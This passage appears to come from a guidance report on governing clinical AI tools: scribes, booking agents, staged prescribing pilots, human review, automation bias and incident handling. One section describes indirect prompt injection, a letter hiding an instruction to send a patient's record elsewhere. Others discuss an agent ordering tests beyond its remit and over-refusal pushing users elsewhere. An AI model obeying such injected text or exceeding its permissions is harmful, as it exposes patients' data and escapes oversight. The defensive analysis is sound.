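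For its scribe, the example group could hold such a review every six months and whenever the supplier adds a function. The reviewers would list what data the product can read, what it retains, where it can write and what it can suggest. They would then read 50 recent outputs and describe what the product appears to be for, without looking at the supplier's description. If they write "helps decide on follow-up" but the contract describes a note-taking tool, the group has a problem to take up with the supplier.

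Clinicians are especially important for spotting overreach in products for patients. Delegates at the workshop pointed out that lay users may not know a product's validated purpose, and so may not notice when the product goes beyond it. They suggested that clinicians and the wider health system act as "smoke detectors". A GP whose patient has changed their diet or stopped a medicine on a wellbeing app's advice should have an easy way to report it.

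### Agents and their permissions

An agent can overreach through what it does as well as what it writes. For example, an agent that a hospital bought to book follow-up appointments would overreach if it ordered a blood test because the consultation seemed to call for one. The test-ordering agent in the MHRA's worked examples does not overreach, because its manufacturer designed it to order tests.

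The order may come from the model's own inference or from text that the agent reads. NHS England warns of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will process, and notes that attackers can use it to extract personal data. The same method could also trigger actions. For example, if an agent reads incoming letters, one of them could contain an instruction to send the patient's record to another address. A guardrail that checks only what the hospital's own staff type would miss that instruction.

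The strongest protection is least privilege, a computer security principle that gives each account only the access it needs for its task. A model that follows a written ban on ordering tests 99% of the time will still place ten orders in every 1,000 cases where the ban applies. If its account has no permission to order tests, it will place none, even if a letter it reads prompts it to try or it tries by mistake.

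For an appointment agent in the example group, least privilege could mean the following:

- The agent has its own account and does not borrow the clinician's, which would carry permission to prescribe.
- It can read the current patient's follow-up plan and the clinic calendar, but not other patients' records.
- It can create and move appointments but has no access to orders, prescriptions or outgoing letters.
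- It can propose an urgent appointment, but a member of staff has to confirm it.
- It can make at most 60 bookings an hour.

The record system should log every action the agent attempts, including those the system refuses. Each entry should include the time, the patient, the tool, the exact request, the agent's version and the name of anyone who approved the action. The agent's description of what it did should not replace the log, because it is generated text and may be wrong.

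Staff can then run a daily search for actions that required approval but have none on record. There should be no such cases, so even one justifies an investigation. Refused attempts can also show that an update has changed the agent's behaviour, even when no patient has received an unauthorised test. For example, an agent that normally tries to open the ordering system once a month might try 30 times in the week after an update.

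Permissions do not ensure that a permitted action is sensible. For example, the appointment agent could write "needs troponin before the visit" in a booking's comments field, and a nurse might then take the blood. The group can prevent this by replacing the comments field with a fixed list of reasons, or by running the output classifier on the comments. The group also needs to review the agent's permissions whenever it gains a new task, because temporary access tends to become permanent.

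### Disclaimers and blocked functions

A disclaimer does not change the output. An AI scribe's on-screen warning that the product is not for diagnosis leaves "likely angina" in the draft, and the specialist who receives the referral letter never sees the warning. The MHRA likewise regards warnings as the weakest measure. Numan accepts in its risk list that users may take Nu's guidance as medical advice even when the app displays disclaimers.

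The MHRA observed that workshop participants treated wording and disclaimers as meaningful signs of a product's purpose when they discussed the question in general. When they considered a specific product, they relied much more on what it did and how people would use it. A disclaimer may help an attentive user understand a product's limits, but a hospital should not lower a hazard's score because of it.

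Softer wording has much the same weakness. The workshop's delegates felt that "you have this disease" made a product look like a medical device, whereas "you may have this disease" left the decision to the user. A manufacturer could respond by adding "may" to every suggestion. A patient who reads that they may have cancer will probably act on it, just as they would if the "may" were missing, so a reviewer should count both versions as a suggested diagnosis.

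Switching off a function works better than asking staff not to use it, because there is then no output for anyone to misread. A hospital that has bought a scribe only for notes should have the supplier disable any "generated insights" option for the whole organisation. NHS England's guidance includes questions that help to find such functions, such as whether the screen shows prompts that recommend treatment or next steps.

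Blocking is also limited, because removing an "insights" button does not stop the model from writing the same content in an ordinary summary. For a scribe, the most useful combination is therefore to disable functions the hospital does not need, restrict the template headings and check the output against the transcript. Input guardrails add some protection against rare misuse. For agents, limiting permissions comes first, because an action may take effect before anyone reads about it.

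### Whether strict limits push people to other chatbots

Delegates at the Airlock workshop objected that a regulated product that refuses too many requests may lead people to put the same questions to a general chatbot, which may have no such limits. The hospital's care would then be less safe, even though its product appeared safer. NHS England acknowledges part of this risk, warning that some staff may use products outside their organisation's supervision.

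The delegates replied that limits improve safety by keeping a product within its validated uses. They also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. The MHRA reports both as the delegates' opinions and gives no data on how many users switch.

The second part of the reply is of little use to a hospital, which has no control over what general chatbots do. The first part depends on how many people switch and how much riskier their new source is. Let *q* be the share of refused users who go to a chatbot, *r* the risk of harm from an answer by the hospital's product and *c* the risk from the chatbot's answer. Refusing reduces harm from wrong answers if

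*q* × *c* < *r*, or *q* < *r* / *c*.

If the chatbot is twice as risky, for example because it has no access to the patient's record, refusing helps as long as fewer than half of the users switch to it. If it is five times as risky, fewer than one in five must switch. The calculation leaves out the benefit of correct answers, and counting it would strengthen the objection. It also leaves out the hospital's ability to check and correct answers in its own systems, which is a reason to give people a supervised alternative.

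The objection matters mainly when a user wants an answer and the product refuses to give it. It is much weaker for unprompted additions, because a doctor who never asked the scribe for a diagnosis will not turn to a chatbot if the Shell removes the diagnosis. It also does not apply to an agent's permissions, since a clinician who wants a blood test can order it in the usual way.

In those cases the tool should direct the user to another source of help when it refuses. If clinicians ask the scribe about doses, it can link to the hospital's prescribing guide, and if a patient asks Nu about a blood result, it can pass a message to a clinician. The log of refused requests shows which needs are common. If 30 doctors a week ask a note-taking tool for treatment options, the hospital should consider buying and testing a product intended for that purpose.

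## Human review as a safeguard, and how it weakens

All three entries in the example group's risk register list a clinician reading and signing the note as the existing control. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in three deployed scribes, calls the clinician's signature the usual reassurance about these products. In its register, the group assumes that clinicians catch three out of four faulty notes, but nobody in the group has measured this.

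### What a review needs

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that would define "meaningful review" of clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician would have to judge each patient's output individually before the patient receives it, and be free to alter or refuse it. Five arrangements would fall short:

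- spot checks on some of the outputs,
- checks made once the patient already has the output,
- confirmation merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork,
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing, and
- review by someone with too heavy a load, or without the time or information to judge each output.

The text may change before the legislature considers it in 2027, but a hospital can already check its own arrangements against the list. The last item is the hardest to satisfy.

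A reviewer without the source document can spot an odd sentence but will usually miss an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted. A doctor who signs a note straight after the consultation still remembers what the patient said, but one who signs 15 notes at the end of the day, or signs for a colleague, is in much the same position as those physicians unless the transcript is close at hand.

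Review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and other fields. At that pace, editing the example group's 1,000 notes a day would take 75 hours of clinicians' time. If the scribe saves four minutes of typing per note, a careful review takes more time than the scribe saves, and clinicians will probably cut it short regardless of the policy.

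A reviewer's competence matters even for simple errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

Clinicians who have the authority to reject an AI's output may be reluctant to use it. Nonalgorithmic summarises an experiment in which 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the plaintiff, but 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with a flag that looks wrong. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the share to 48.8%, so a hospital that records its tools' false-alarm rates may also protect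 its staff.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that distinguishes automation bias from complacency, a general tendency to rely on the automated system, and explains both as problems of attention. A complacent doctor skims the scribe's note and misses "10 mg", which more reading time would help prevent. A doctor with automation bias sees "10 mg", remembers saying 1 mg, and decides the scribe must have heard correctly, so more reading time would not help.

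*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how physicians respond to wrong advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system, judged whether its cited sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

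Physicians kept their answer in 64.6% of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. Part of this difference may arise because physicians who were already persuaded by CORA's answer more readily saw support in the source, despite the instruction to judge the two separately. Either way, a scribe that links each sentence to the transcript lets the reader check the note but can also make checking feel unnecessary.

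*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower figure from pathology, where experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

The 7% looks reassuring mainly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Physicians in the CORA study abandoned a correct answer in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those in which they were right and CORA was wrong. For a risk register, the useful figure is the share of AI errors that get past the reviewer, so the denominator has to be the number of faulty outputs.

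Experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On images with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training was strongly protective, but it had only about 20 participants.

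None of these experiments involved signing a scribe's note, which is easier to check in some ways and harder in others. The doctor was present at the consultation, and remembering a dose is easier than rating a mammogram. But the physicians in the CORA study committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a doctor reviewing a note sees the finished draft first. A note also contains dozens of statements, and nothing indicates which of them need attention.

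The closest evidence comes from ordinary speech recognition, where *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those drafts were so poor that reviewers had every reason to check them closely, and they have much less reason to do so when the drafts come from a good AI scribe.

### How reliable output lowers scrutiny

The MHRA concluded from the AI Airlock's second phase that human oversight changes over a product's life and may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. Its main example is TORTUS, the scribe whose guardrails the previous section described. TORTUS achieved a "real-world precision score" of 0.989, and workshop delegates expected that users would check output less closely when it is consistently good.

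The MHRA's discussion of oversight gives the precision score without defining it. Precision normally means the share of a system's positive results that are correct. For a scribe, it would most naturally mean the share of statements in a note that the conversation supports. This fits TORTUS's own case study, in which about 1% of passages in live notes lacked support when the product's output check was on. If so, the score does not measure omissions, the severity of errors or how carefully anyone read the notes.

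At a precision of 0.989, a note with 40 statements has a 36% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement, if errors fall independently. Most of these errors will be trivial, which is part of what makes review difficult. In the example group, 1% of notes contain a clinically important error, so a doctor who signs 20 notes a day sees about one such note every five working days and gets used to finding nothing important in the rest.

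The table shows what happens to the group's notes if its clinicians read less carefully while the scribe still produces ten faulty drafts a day. All the figures are illustrative, and the last column uses the register's assumption that one in 1,000 faulty signed notes leads to a severe injury.

| Faulty notes that clinicians catch | Faulty notes signed per day | Faulty notes signed per year | Severe injuries expected per year |
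|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 730 | 0.7 |
| 75% (the register's assumption) | 2.5 | about 900 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 6 | 2,190 | 2.2 |

If clinicians catch 40% of faulty drafts instead of 80%, they sign three times as many faulty notes, and testing the model would not reveal the problem. This decline can even outweigh an improvement in the model. If an update cuts the number of faulty drafts from ten a day to five and clinicians respond by catching 40% instead of 80%, they sign three faulty notes a day, up from two before the update.

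The MHRA attributes the concern about falling scrutiny to the delegates and reports no measurement of it. The FAMOS trial could not distinguish complacency from well-founded trust. The mechanism is still plausible enough to justify a hospital measuring it locally. In the workshop on change control, delegates described overreliance as a product of the system, the clinical setting and work pressure rather than a failing of individuals (MHRA), so reminding doctors to read carefully is a weak remedy. The delegates held manufacturers responsible for designs that support real review.

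### Measuring how carefully clinicians read

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because the record system already logs when a clinician opens and signs each draft. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read. If a clinic signs half its notes of that length within ten seconds, clinicians are not reading those notes in full. Longer times are harder to interpret, since a draft can sit open while the doctor takes a phone call. The measure also stops working once staff know there is a target, because they can easily leave a note open for longer. The group should tell clinicians that it logs review time, report the figures by clinic, and keep them out of individual appraisals.

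How much clinicians edit the drafts is just as easy to record. In a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service, clinicians accepted an average of 58% of outputs unchanged, although the evaluation found some incorrect output (*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*). That figure does not measure how carefully they read. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, many edits reorganise or condense the text, while others correct details such as drug doses. The group should therefore count changes to doses, names and diagnoses separately from changes of style, and compare those counts with its audit results. Review has got worse if auditors find as many wrong doses in the drafts as they did last year but clinicians correct half as many.

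Staff can measure detection directly by planting known errors in drafts and checking whether the clinician removes them. With 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error from about 67% to 89%, and a rate of 40% from about 28% to 54%. That is enough to tell good review from poor review, but not to detect a drop from 80% to 70%.

Planting errors in live notes is hard to justify. If 50 errors are planted and clinicians catch 40%, they will sign notes containing the other 30. Software could remove the errors before filing, but by then a false result may have influenced the patient's treatment. It is safer to use recorded consultations in a training copy of the record, with the agreement of staff. However, people read more carefully when they know it is a test, and planted errors tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a model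 judge scored 0.94 on constructed errors and 0.83 on errors that physicians had curated. A hospital should therefore treat the catch rate from such a test as an upper limit.

In a second reading, another clinician compares the signed note with the recording. The example group's auditors already do this when they count faulty drafts and faulty signed notes in the same consultations. In 12 weeks they check 2,400 consultations and should find about 24 faulty drafts. If five of those are still faulty after signing, clinicians caught 79%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. If 14 are still faulty, the clinicians' review has clearly failed.

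The result depends heavily on how strict the second reader is. In *One note in three*, changing only the instructions to an AI reviewer raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Auditors therefore need written criteria that stay the same from year to year. Second readings also require the hospital to keep recordings of patients for longer, which patients should know about. An auditor who finds a wrong dose in a signed note has to get the note corrected and, where necessary, the patient contacted, as well as counting the error.

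The second reading is the best of the four measures to base the register on, because it uses real errors and harms nobody. Review time and edits are useful between audits for deciding whether to check sooner.

### Planned reductions in review

Some developers want to reduce review once a product has a proven record. DeepX's Dermosight helps triage suspicious skin lesions in pharmacies, and a clinician confirms its output. At the Airlock workshop, the company explored whether a predetermined change control plan could allow it to reduce this confirmation in stages (MHRA). Delegates thought a change that reduces oversight was more likely to be significant, but did not settle how to classify it. They also thought a plan should not cover changes that nobody can adequately monitor (MHRA).

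That last condition is a serious obstacle for DeepX. While a clinician confirms every lesion, each disagreement is a record of a possible error. Without that confirmation, there is no such record, and a missed melanoma may go unnoticed for months. A staged plan would have to keep a random sample of lesions under full review, plus extra cases from patients with darker skin, for whom there is the least evidence.

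Utah is trying staged reductions in physician review on real patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's app began prescribing eight topical acne medicines there without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10%.

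The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians review each of the app's prescriptions in the first stage, and sets out the conditions for advancing a stage. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who is not suitable for the drug.

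Reviewing 100 patients can expose a bad product but is not enough to establish that a product is safe. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. Serious errors are rarer, so they are easier to miss. By the rule of three, finding none in 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and finding none in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 500 has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of not appearing in all 500.

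The hard-stop condition is less strict than it sounds because only unsuitable patients can test it. If, for illustration, 5% of applicants are unsuitable, the first stage includes about five of them. An app that stops all five could still miss as many as 45% of such patients. Nolla could estimate the miss rate much more accurately by running several hundred prepared cases of unsuitable patients through the app.

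Monthly sampling is slower still. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, for example, an error that affects one in 500 produces two bad prescriptions a month, and a 10% sample misses both about four months out of five. On average, a reviewer would first see a bad prescription after five months.

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, called the first hundred patients critically important but said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The company says its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests (NDTV Profit, *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*). If both figures describe the same tests, there were up to about 400 disagreements, and analysing them would reveal more about rare errors than the first hundred patients can.

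Automation bias can also inflate agreement rates, since a physician who sees the app's choice first may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. In the NHS medication study, Normand and colleagues put this effect at about eight percentage points, more than the five points of disagreement that Nolla's 95% threshold allows. Having one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice would largely solve the problem.

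The arrangement is still reasonable for acne creams, because the likely side effects are dryness and peeling and patients check in every week. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug such as a blood thinner. Under Utah's draft law, neither checking afterwards nor checking a sample would count as meaningful review, so a product at Nolla's later stages could operate only under a special agreement with the state, as Nolla does now.

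An older pilot in Utah shows the value of reviewing everything at first. Doctronic's system proposes renewals of existing prescriptions, and over five months physicians agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% over the first 250 cases before physicians may switch to checking renewals after they are issued. In early November, ten months after the launch, a practitioner was still authorising every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

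### Comparison with clinicians' own notes

Supporters of scribes reply that doctors' own notes contain errors too, so it is unfair to expect a scribe to make none. Some of the Airlock's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves (MHRA). The advisers also discussed combining the frequency of errors with their severity, though severity is often clear only in retrospect.

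The study of emergency discharge notes supports the reply. Its audit of 50 drafts found six with an omission. Six physicians had also written their own notes for those six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers concluded that the missing details were probably unimportant, although it is also possible that doctors and models overlook the same things. Either way, these omissions are weak evidence against the model. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a figure of 70% of drafts with at least one error, but such figures are also hard to interpret without the same count for notes that clinicians write themselves.

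The hospital should compare the scribe with current practice. Nobody reviews a typed note before it enters the record, so typed notes should be compared with signed scribe notes, not with drafts. The same auditors should check both against recordings, using the same criteria and without knowing which is which. They should also grade severity, because a scribe with fewer errors overall could still produce more of the dangerous ones. This comparison would still miss the risk that a faulty model version can repeat the same error in every clinic, whereas errors vary from doctor to doctor.

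The reply also leaves review as necessary as before. If 0.5% of the group's typed notes were faulty (again an illustrative figure), clinicians would file five faulty notes a day without the scribe. With it, they would sign two a day if they caught 80% of its faulty drafts and six if they caught 40%. The scribe would therefore be safer than typing only while clinicians caught more than half of its faulty drafts.

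## Limiting, stopping and repairing a failure

Some errors get past both the release tests and the clinician who signs the note. The harm they do depends largely on how widely the text is shared and how soon someone stops the fault.

### How one error spreads

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. The invitation presumably followed from a false summary that an AI tool called Annie had drafted for his GP practice, which Nolan (2025) describes in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary recorded likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses, and gave the source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to an NHS representative, a member of staff had spotted the mistake and was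 working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original.

Screening lists, medication lists and letter templates all take entries from the record without anyone rereading the source. Coded entries spread furthest, because a computer can act directly on a code for diabetes but has to interpret a sentence about it.

Clinicians also copy text themselves when they start a new note from the last one. Suppose they carry a wrong dose forward at 80% of visits. After five more visits, the error is in 3.7 notes on average, and the latest note has a one in three chance of still containing it. A scribe that reads the record while drafting can do this copying automatically. The wrong dose then passes a groundedness check because it is now in the record.

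A fault in the model itself repeats for every similar patient. The intensive care unit at Bern's university hospital logged each prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found that BEACON's risk scores fell as the time since a patient's last blood test rose from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this pattern because they saw only one plausible score at a time.

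Hospitals that use the same model share its faults. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) uses the first Epic sepsis model as its main example. In the Michigan study, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The paper's other example is an experimental model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.931 on images from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but 0.815 on images from a third. The model had partly learned to recognise which hospital system an image came from, which helped it predict pneumonia because one of the two had far more cases. Staff at either one would have had no reason to suspect this from their own results.

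### A sparse record of incidents

Public accounts of errors in clinical language models mostly describe individual patients. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the first word of "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

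We cannot estimate an error rate from these cases. They are also probably unrepresentative because patients often noticed the errors, and patients will question a disease they don't have but may well accept a wrong dose of a drug they take.

Ordinary incident reporting also misses many harm events. Health systems capture only about half of them and act on fewer, according to a 2026 ECRI report summarised by the Association of Health Care Journalists. If, for example, they captured half of AI-related events and staff recognised AI's part in one in five of those, nine in ten would not be recorded as AI-related.

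### The arithmetic of exposure

The number of faulty drafts that a new fault produces is

cases per day × share affected × days until stopped.

Suppose an update adds a fault to 2% of the example group's 1,000 notes a day, and the group stops it after 14 days. The fault affects 1,000 × 2% × 14 = 280 drafts. If clinicians miss the fault in one draft in four, they sign 70 faulty notes. If each signed note feeds three other places, as in the earlier wrong-dose example, the group must also correct 210 copies.

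Fourteen days is a realistic delay. The fault would raise the average number of faulty notes in the weekly audit from two to six, and the group's control chart would take a little over two weeks to signal a rise of that size.

If the group first releases the update to 5% of users, the same fault affects 14 drafts instead of 280, and clinicians sign three or four of them. But this works only if someone finds the fault before the wider release. A weekly audit of 200 notes from the whole group would include about ten from pilot users, so the new fault would add only one faulty note to the audit every five weeks. The auditors should spend those two weeks reading only pilot notes. In 400 pilot notes, they would expect 12 faulty ones if the update has the fault and four if it doesn't. If they block the wider release when they find eight or more, they catch the fault 91% of the time and block a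 sound update about 5% of the time.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. If users report one in 20 faulty notes, there is a 49% chance that they report none of the 14.

### Limiting how far an error can travel

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) gives the most detailed recommendations on stopping clinical AI. This white paper from Duke University draws on a workshop and interviews with American health systems, suppliers and regulators. It describes current practice and proposes improvements but does not report tests of the controls.

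Duke's early testers caught Scout's dose errors before any reached a patient's chart, which gives some support to partial release. Noori and colleagues suggest logging a model's work in more detail during phased releases and after major updates. Neither source compares a phased release with an immediate one.

Another control is to hold drafts outside the record until a clinician approves them. *ClinGuard*, the governance system discussed earlier, does this for high-risk orders, which an authorised clinician must sign. Its developers have tested it on past records but not in live care. Annie's practice also required a person to review every document before filing it, but the false summary still got through when the reviewer saved the wrong version. The software could have prevented this by discarding the original draft as soon as someone edited it. Checking the sender against a list of real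 hospitals would also have stopped a document from "Health City".

Marking AI-written text helps people trace errors. The London patient found the source of his diagnosis because the entry carried the words "generated by Annie AI". The label did not prevent the invitation, and it would have been lost if someone had copied the text into another note. A hospital can keep the link to the source by attaching the draft's identification number to every code, medicine and letter that comes from it. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the main American hospital accreditor and an industry coalition, recommends telling patients when AI directly affects their care. This is worthwhile, but a general notice does not show which sentences the software wrote.

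Limits on volume get less attention in clinical guidance, although Joyce and colleagues list temporary use restrictions as a possible safeguard. The Bern hospital has used a volume limit in live care. Its logs showed that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. These alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians.

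The example group could hold the scribe's outgoing letters for 24 hours after each version change. If someone noticed the fault within that time, no specialist would have received a faulty referral. Urgent letters could not wait, so a second person would need to read them.

### Stopping the system

Joyce and colleagues recommend that a hospital set safety thresholds before launch and decide in advance what will happen when a tool crosses one. A person usually makes the decision at that point, but in an automatic stop, software acts first. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) gives a short code example in which a daily or weekly job compares the model's results with a baseline. The job opens an incident if the results have changed too much, and returns to an earlier version or a shadow run if the change breaches a safety limit. The paper's main results,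 from a model of hospital stays and a radiology tool, concern accuracy and use, so they are not evidence that the stop works.

*ClinGuard* has a "circuit breaker" that reduces an agent's freedom to act when its results get worse. An agent that has been booking appointments might have to propose them to staff instead. The rules are outside the agent, so they stay in place when the model is replaced.

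Automatic stops work well for clear violations, such as an agent placing an order without the required approval or the same tenfold dose appearing in three patients' notes. They work less well for statistical alarms, which can go off by chance. If ten triggers each stop the scribe by chance once a year, clinics will lose it ten times a year, and someone will probably disable the triggers. An alarm from the control chart should therefore go to a person instead of stopping the scribe automatically.

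That person needs to be named and have the authority to act. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming who is accountable for final safety decisions, and reassigning the role when that person changes jobs. They also recommend that, as far as possible, separate teams oversee and run a tool. Separation helps because the people who championed a product may be slow to admit that it has failed.

*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* gives a hospital committee the power to retire a tool without the agreement of the department that introduced it. This works for a product that repeatedly performs poorly, but a committee is too slow for an emergency. If staff discover the 2% fault on a Friday and the committee doesn't meet until Tuesday, the scribe will produce another 80 faulty drafts in the meantime, and clinicians will sign 20 of them. The example group could let the manager on call stop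 the scribe at any hour, but require the deputy medical director's approval to restart it. The group could then easily reverse a mistaken stop, and nobody could quietly switch a faulty version back on.

Rollback does not undo what the faulty version has already done. If an appointment agent has moved 400 bookings to the wrong clinic, those patients still have the wrong appointments. *ClinGuard* therefore attaches a rollback plan to each approved action, setting out how to reverse it. Actions that cannot be reversed, such as taking a blood test or sending a letter that a specialist has since read, have no such plan and most need approval beforehand.

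The manual fallback is what staff do while the tool is off. Joyce and colleagues call for a substitute workflow for any tool that a hospital may take offline, but they give no results from a rehearsal. An untested plan may leave out something basic, such as where to find the old note templates. The example group could switch the scribe off in one clinic for a morning twice a year. The manager would record how late the clinic finished and whether doctors who had joined since the launch could write complete notes without the scribe.

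### Finding the affected patients and correcting their records

After a stop, staff should first suspend automatic deletion. If the supplier deletes transcripts after 14 days and staff discover a fault two weeks after it began, the transcripts from the first day of the fault will be deleted that same day. Staff should also save the prompt, the settings, the model's version number and the system logs before anyone installs a correction.

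MedLog, the format that Noori and colleagues propose, has a record for each use of a model, with nine fields:

- the time and an identification number,
- the model and its version,
- the user or program that called it,
- the patient,
- the inputs,
- the model's intermediate steps,
- the output,
- what happened afterwards, and
- any feedback.

The researchers piloted MedLog at four sites in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or about 1,050 per patient. To save space, a hospital can keep detailed records for only a sample of uses. It should still keep a short record of every use, because a 10% sample would identify only about seven of the 70 patients with a faulty signed note.

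The log must also be trustworthy, especially if the hospital and the supplier later disagree about who caused an injury. In *ClinGuard*, each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. The fingerprints alone don't reveal whether someone with high-level access has deleted the end of the log or replaced all of it, so the hospital should keep a copy elsewhere.

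The example group can use the log to list all 14,000 notes that the faulty version produced in two weeks. Checking them against the transcripts at five minutes each would take nearly 1,170 hours. The group's model judge, which catches 80% of faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, would flag about 750 notes, which staff could read in 63 hours. But it would miss 14 of the 70 faulty notes. Since staff now know what the fault looks like, they can then run a narrower search for treatments in the last line that do not appear in the transcript. If the version had been released to only 5% of users, it would have produced 700 notes, and staff could read every one in 58 hours.

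Corrections should begin with whatever someone might act on soonest, usually prescriptions and pending orders. Referrals and letters come next, then the notes. The old text should remain visible and be marked as corrected, because another doctor may already have made a decision based on it. Correcting the London patient's record required removing the diabetes code and taking him off the screening list, as well as correcting the summary.

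A correction sent to another organisation can get lost just as a referral can. *ClinGuard* tracks each referral until the recipient confirms it, and the same method would suit corrections. The case would stay open until the family doctor's practice confirmed that it had changed the dose.

Patients need to know what was wrong in their record, whether anyone acted on it and what they should do now. In England, the statutory duty of candour requires health providers to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, but hospitals should also write to other affected patients, because a patient who knows about a false diagnosis can spot a copy that the search missed. Clinicians should receive a list of their own affected patients, rather than a general warning email, so that they know whom to call.

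Finally, the incident goes into the risk register. It may add a cause nobody had listed, such as a save button that files the wrong version. It also replaces some guesses with measurements, including how long the group took to notice the fault and how many faulty drafts clinicians signed.

### Where to report an incident

The available routes depend on the country and on whether the product is a medical device.

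| Route | What it takes | Main limit for a scribe error |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own incident system | Harm and near misses involving any product | Staff must recognise that AI played a part |
| Yellow Card, run by the MHRA | Suspected problems with medicines and devices, from staff or patients | A plain note-taking scribe is not a device |
| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices | Many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority |
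| American patient safety organisations | Confidential reports from hospitals and clinicians | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission's sentinel-event process | Deaths and severe harm | Not meant for near misses |
| CHAI's Health AI Registry | Voluntary, anonymous reports about AI | Still only planned when the 2025 guidance came out |

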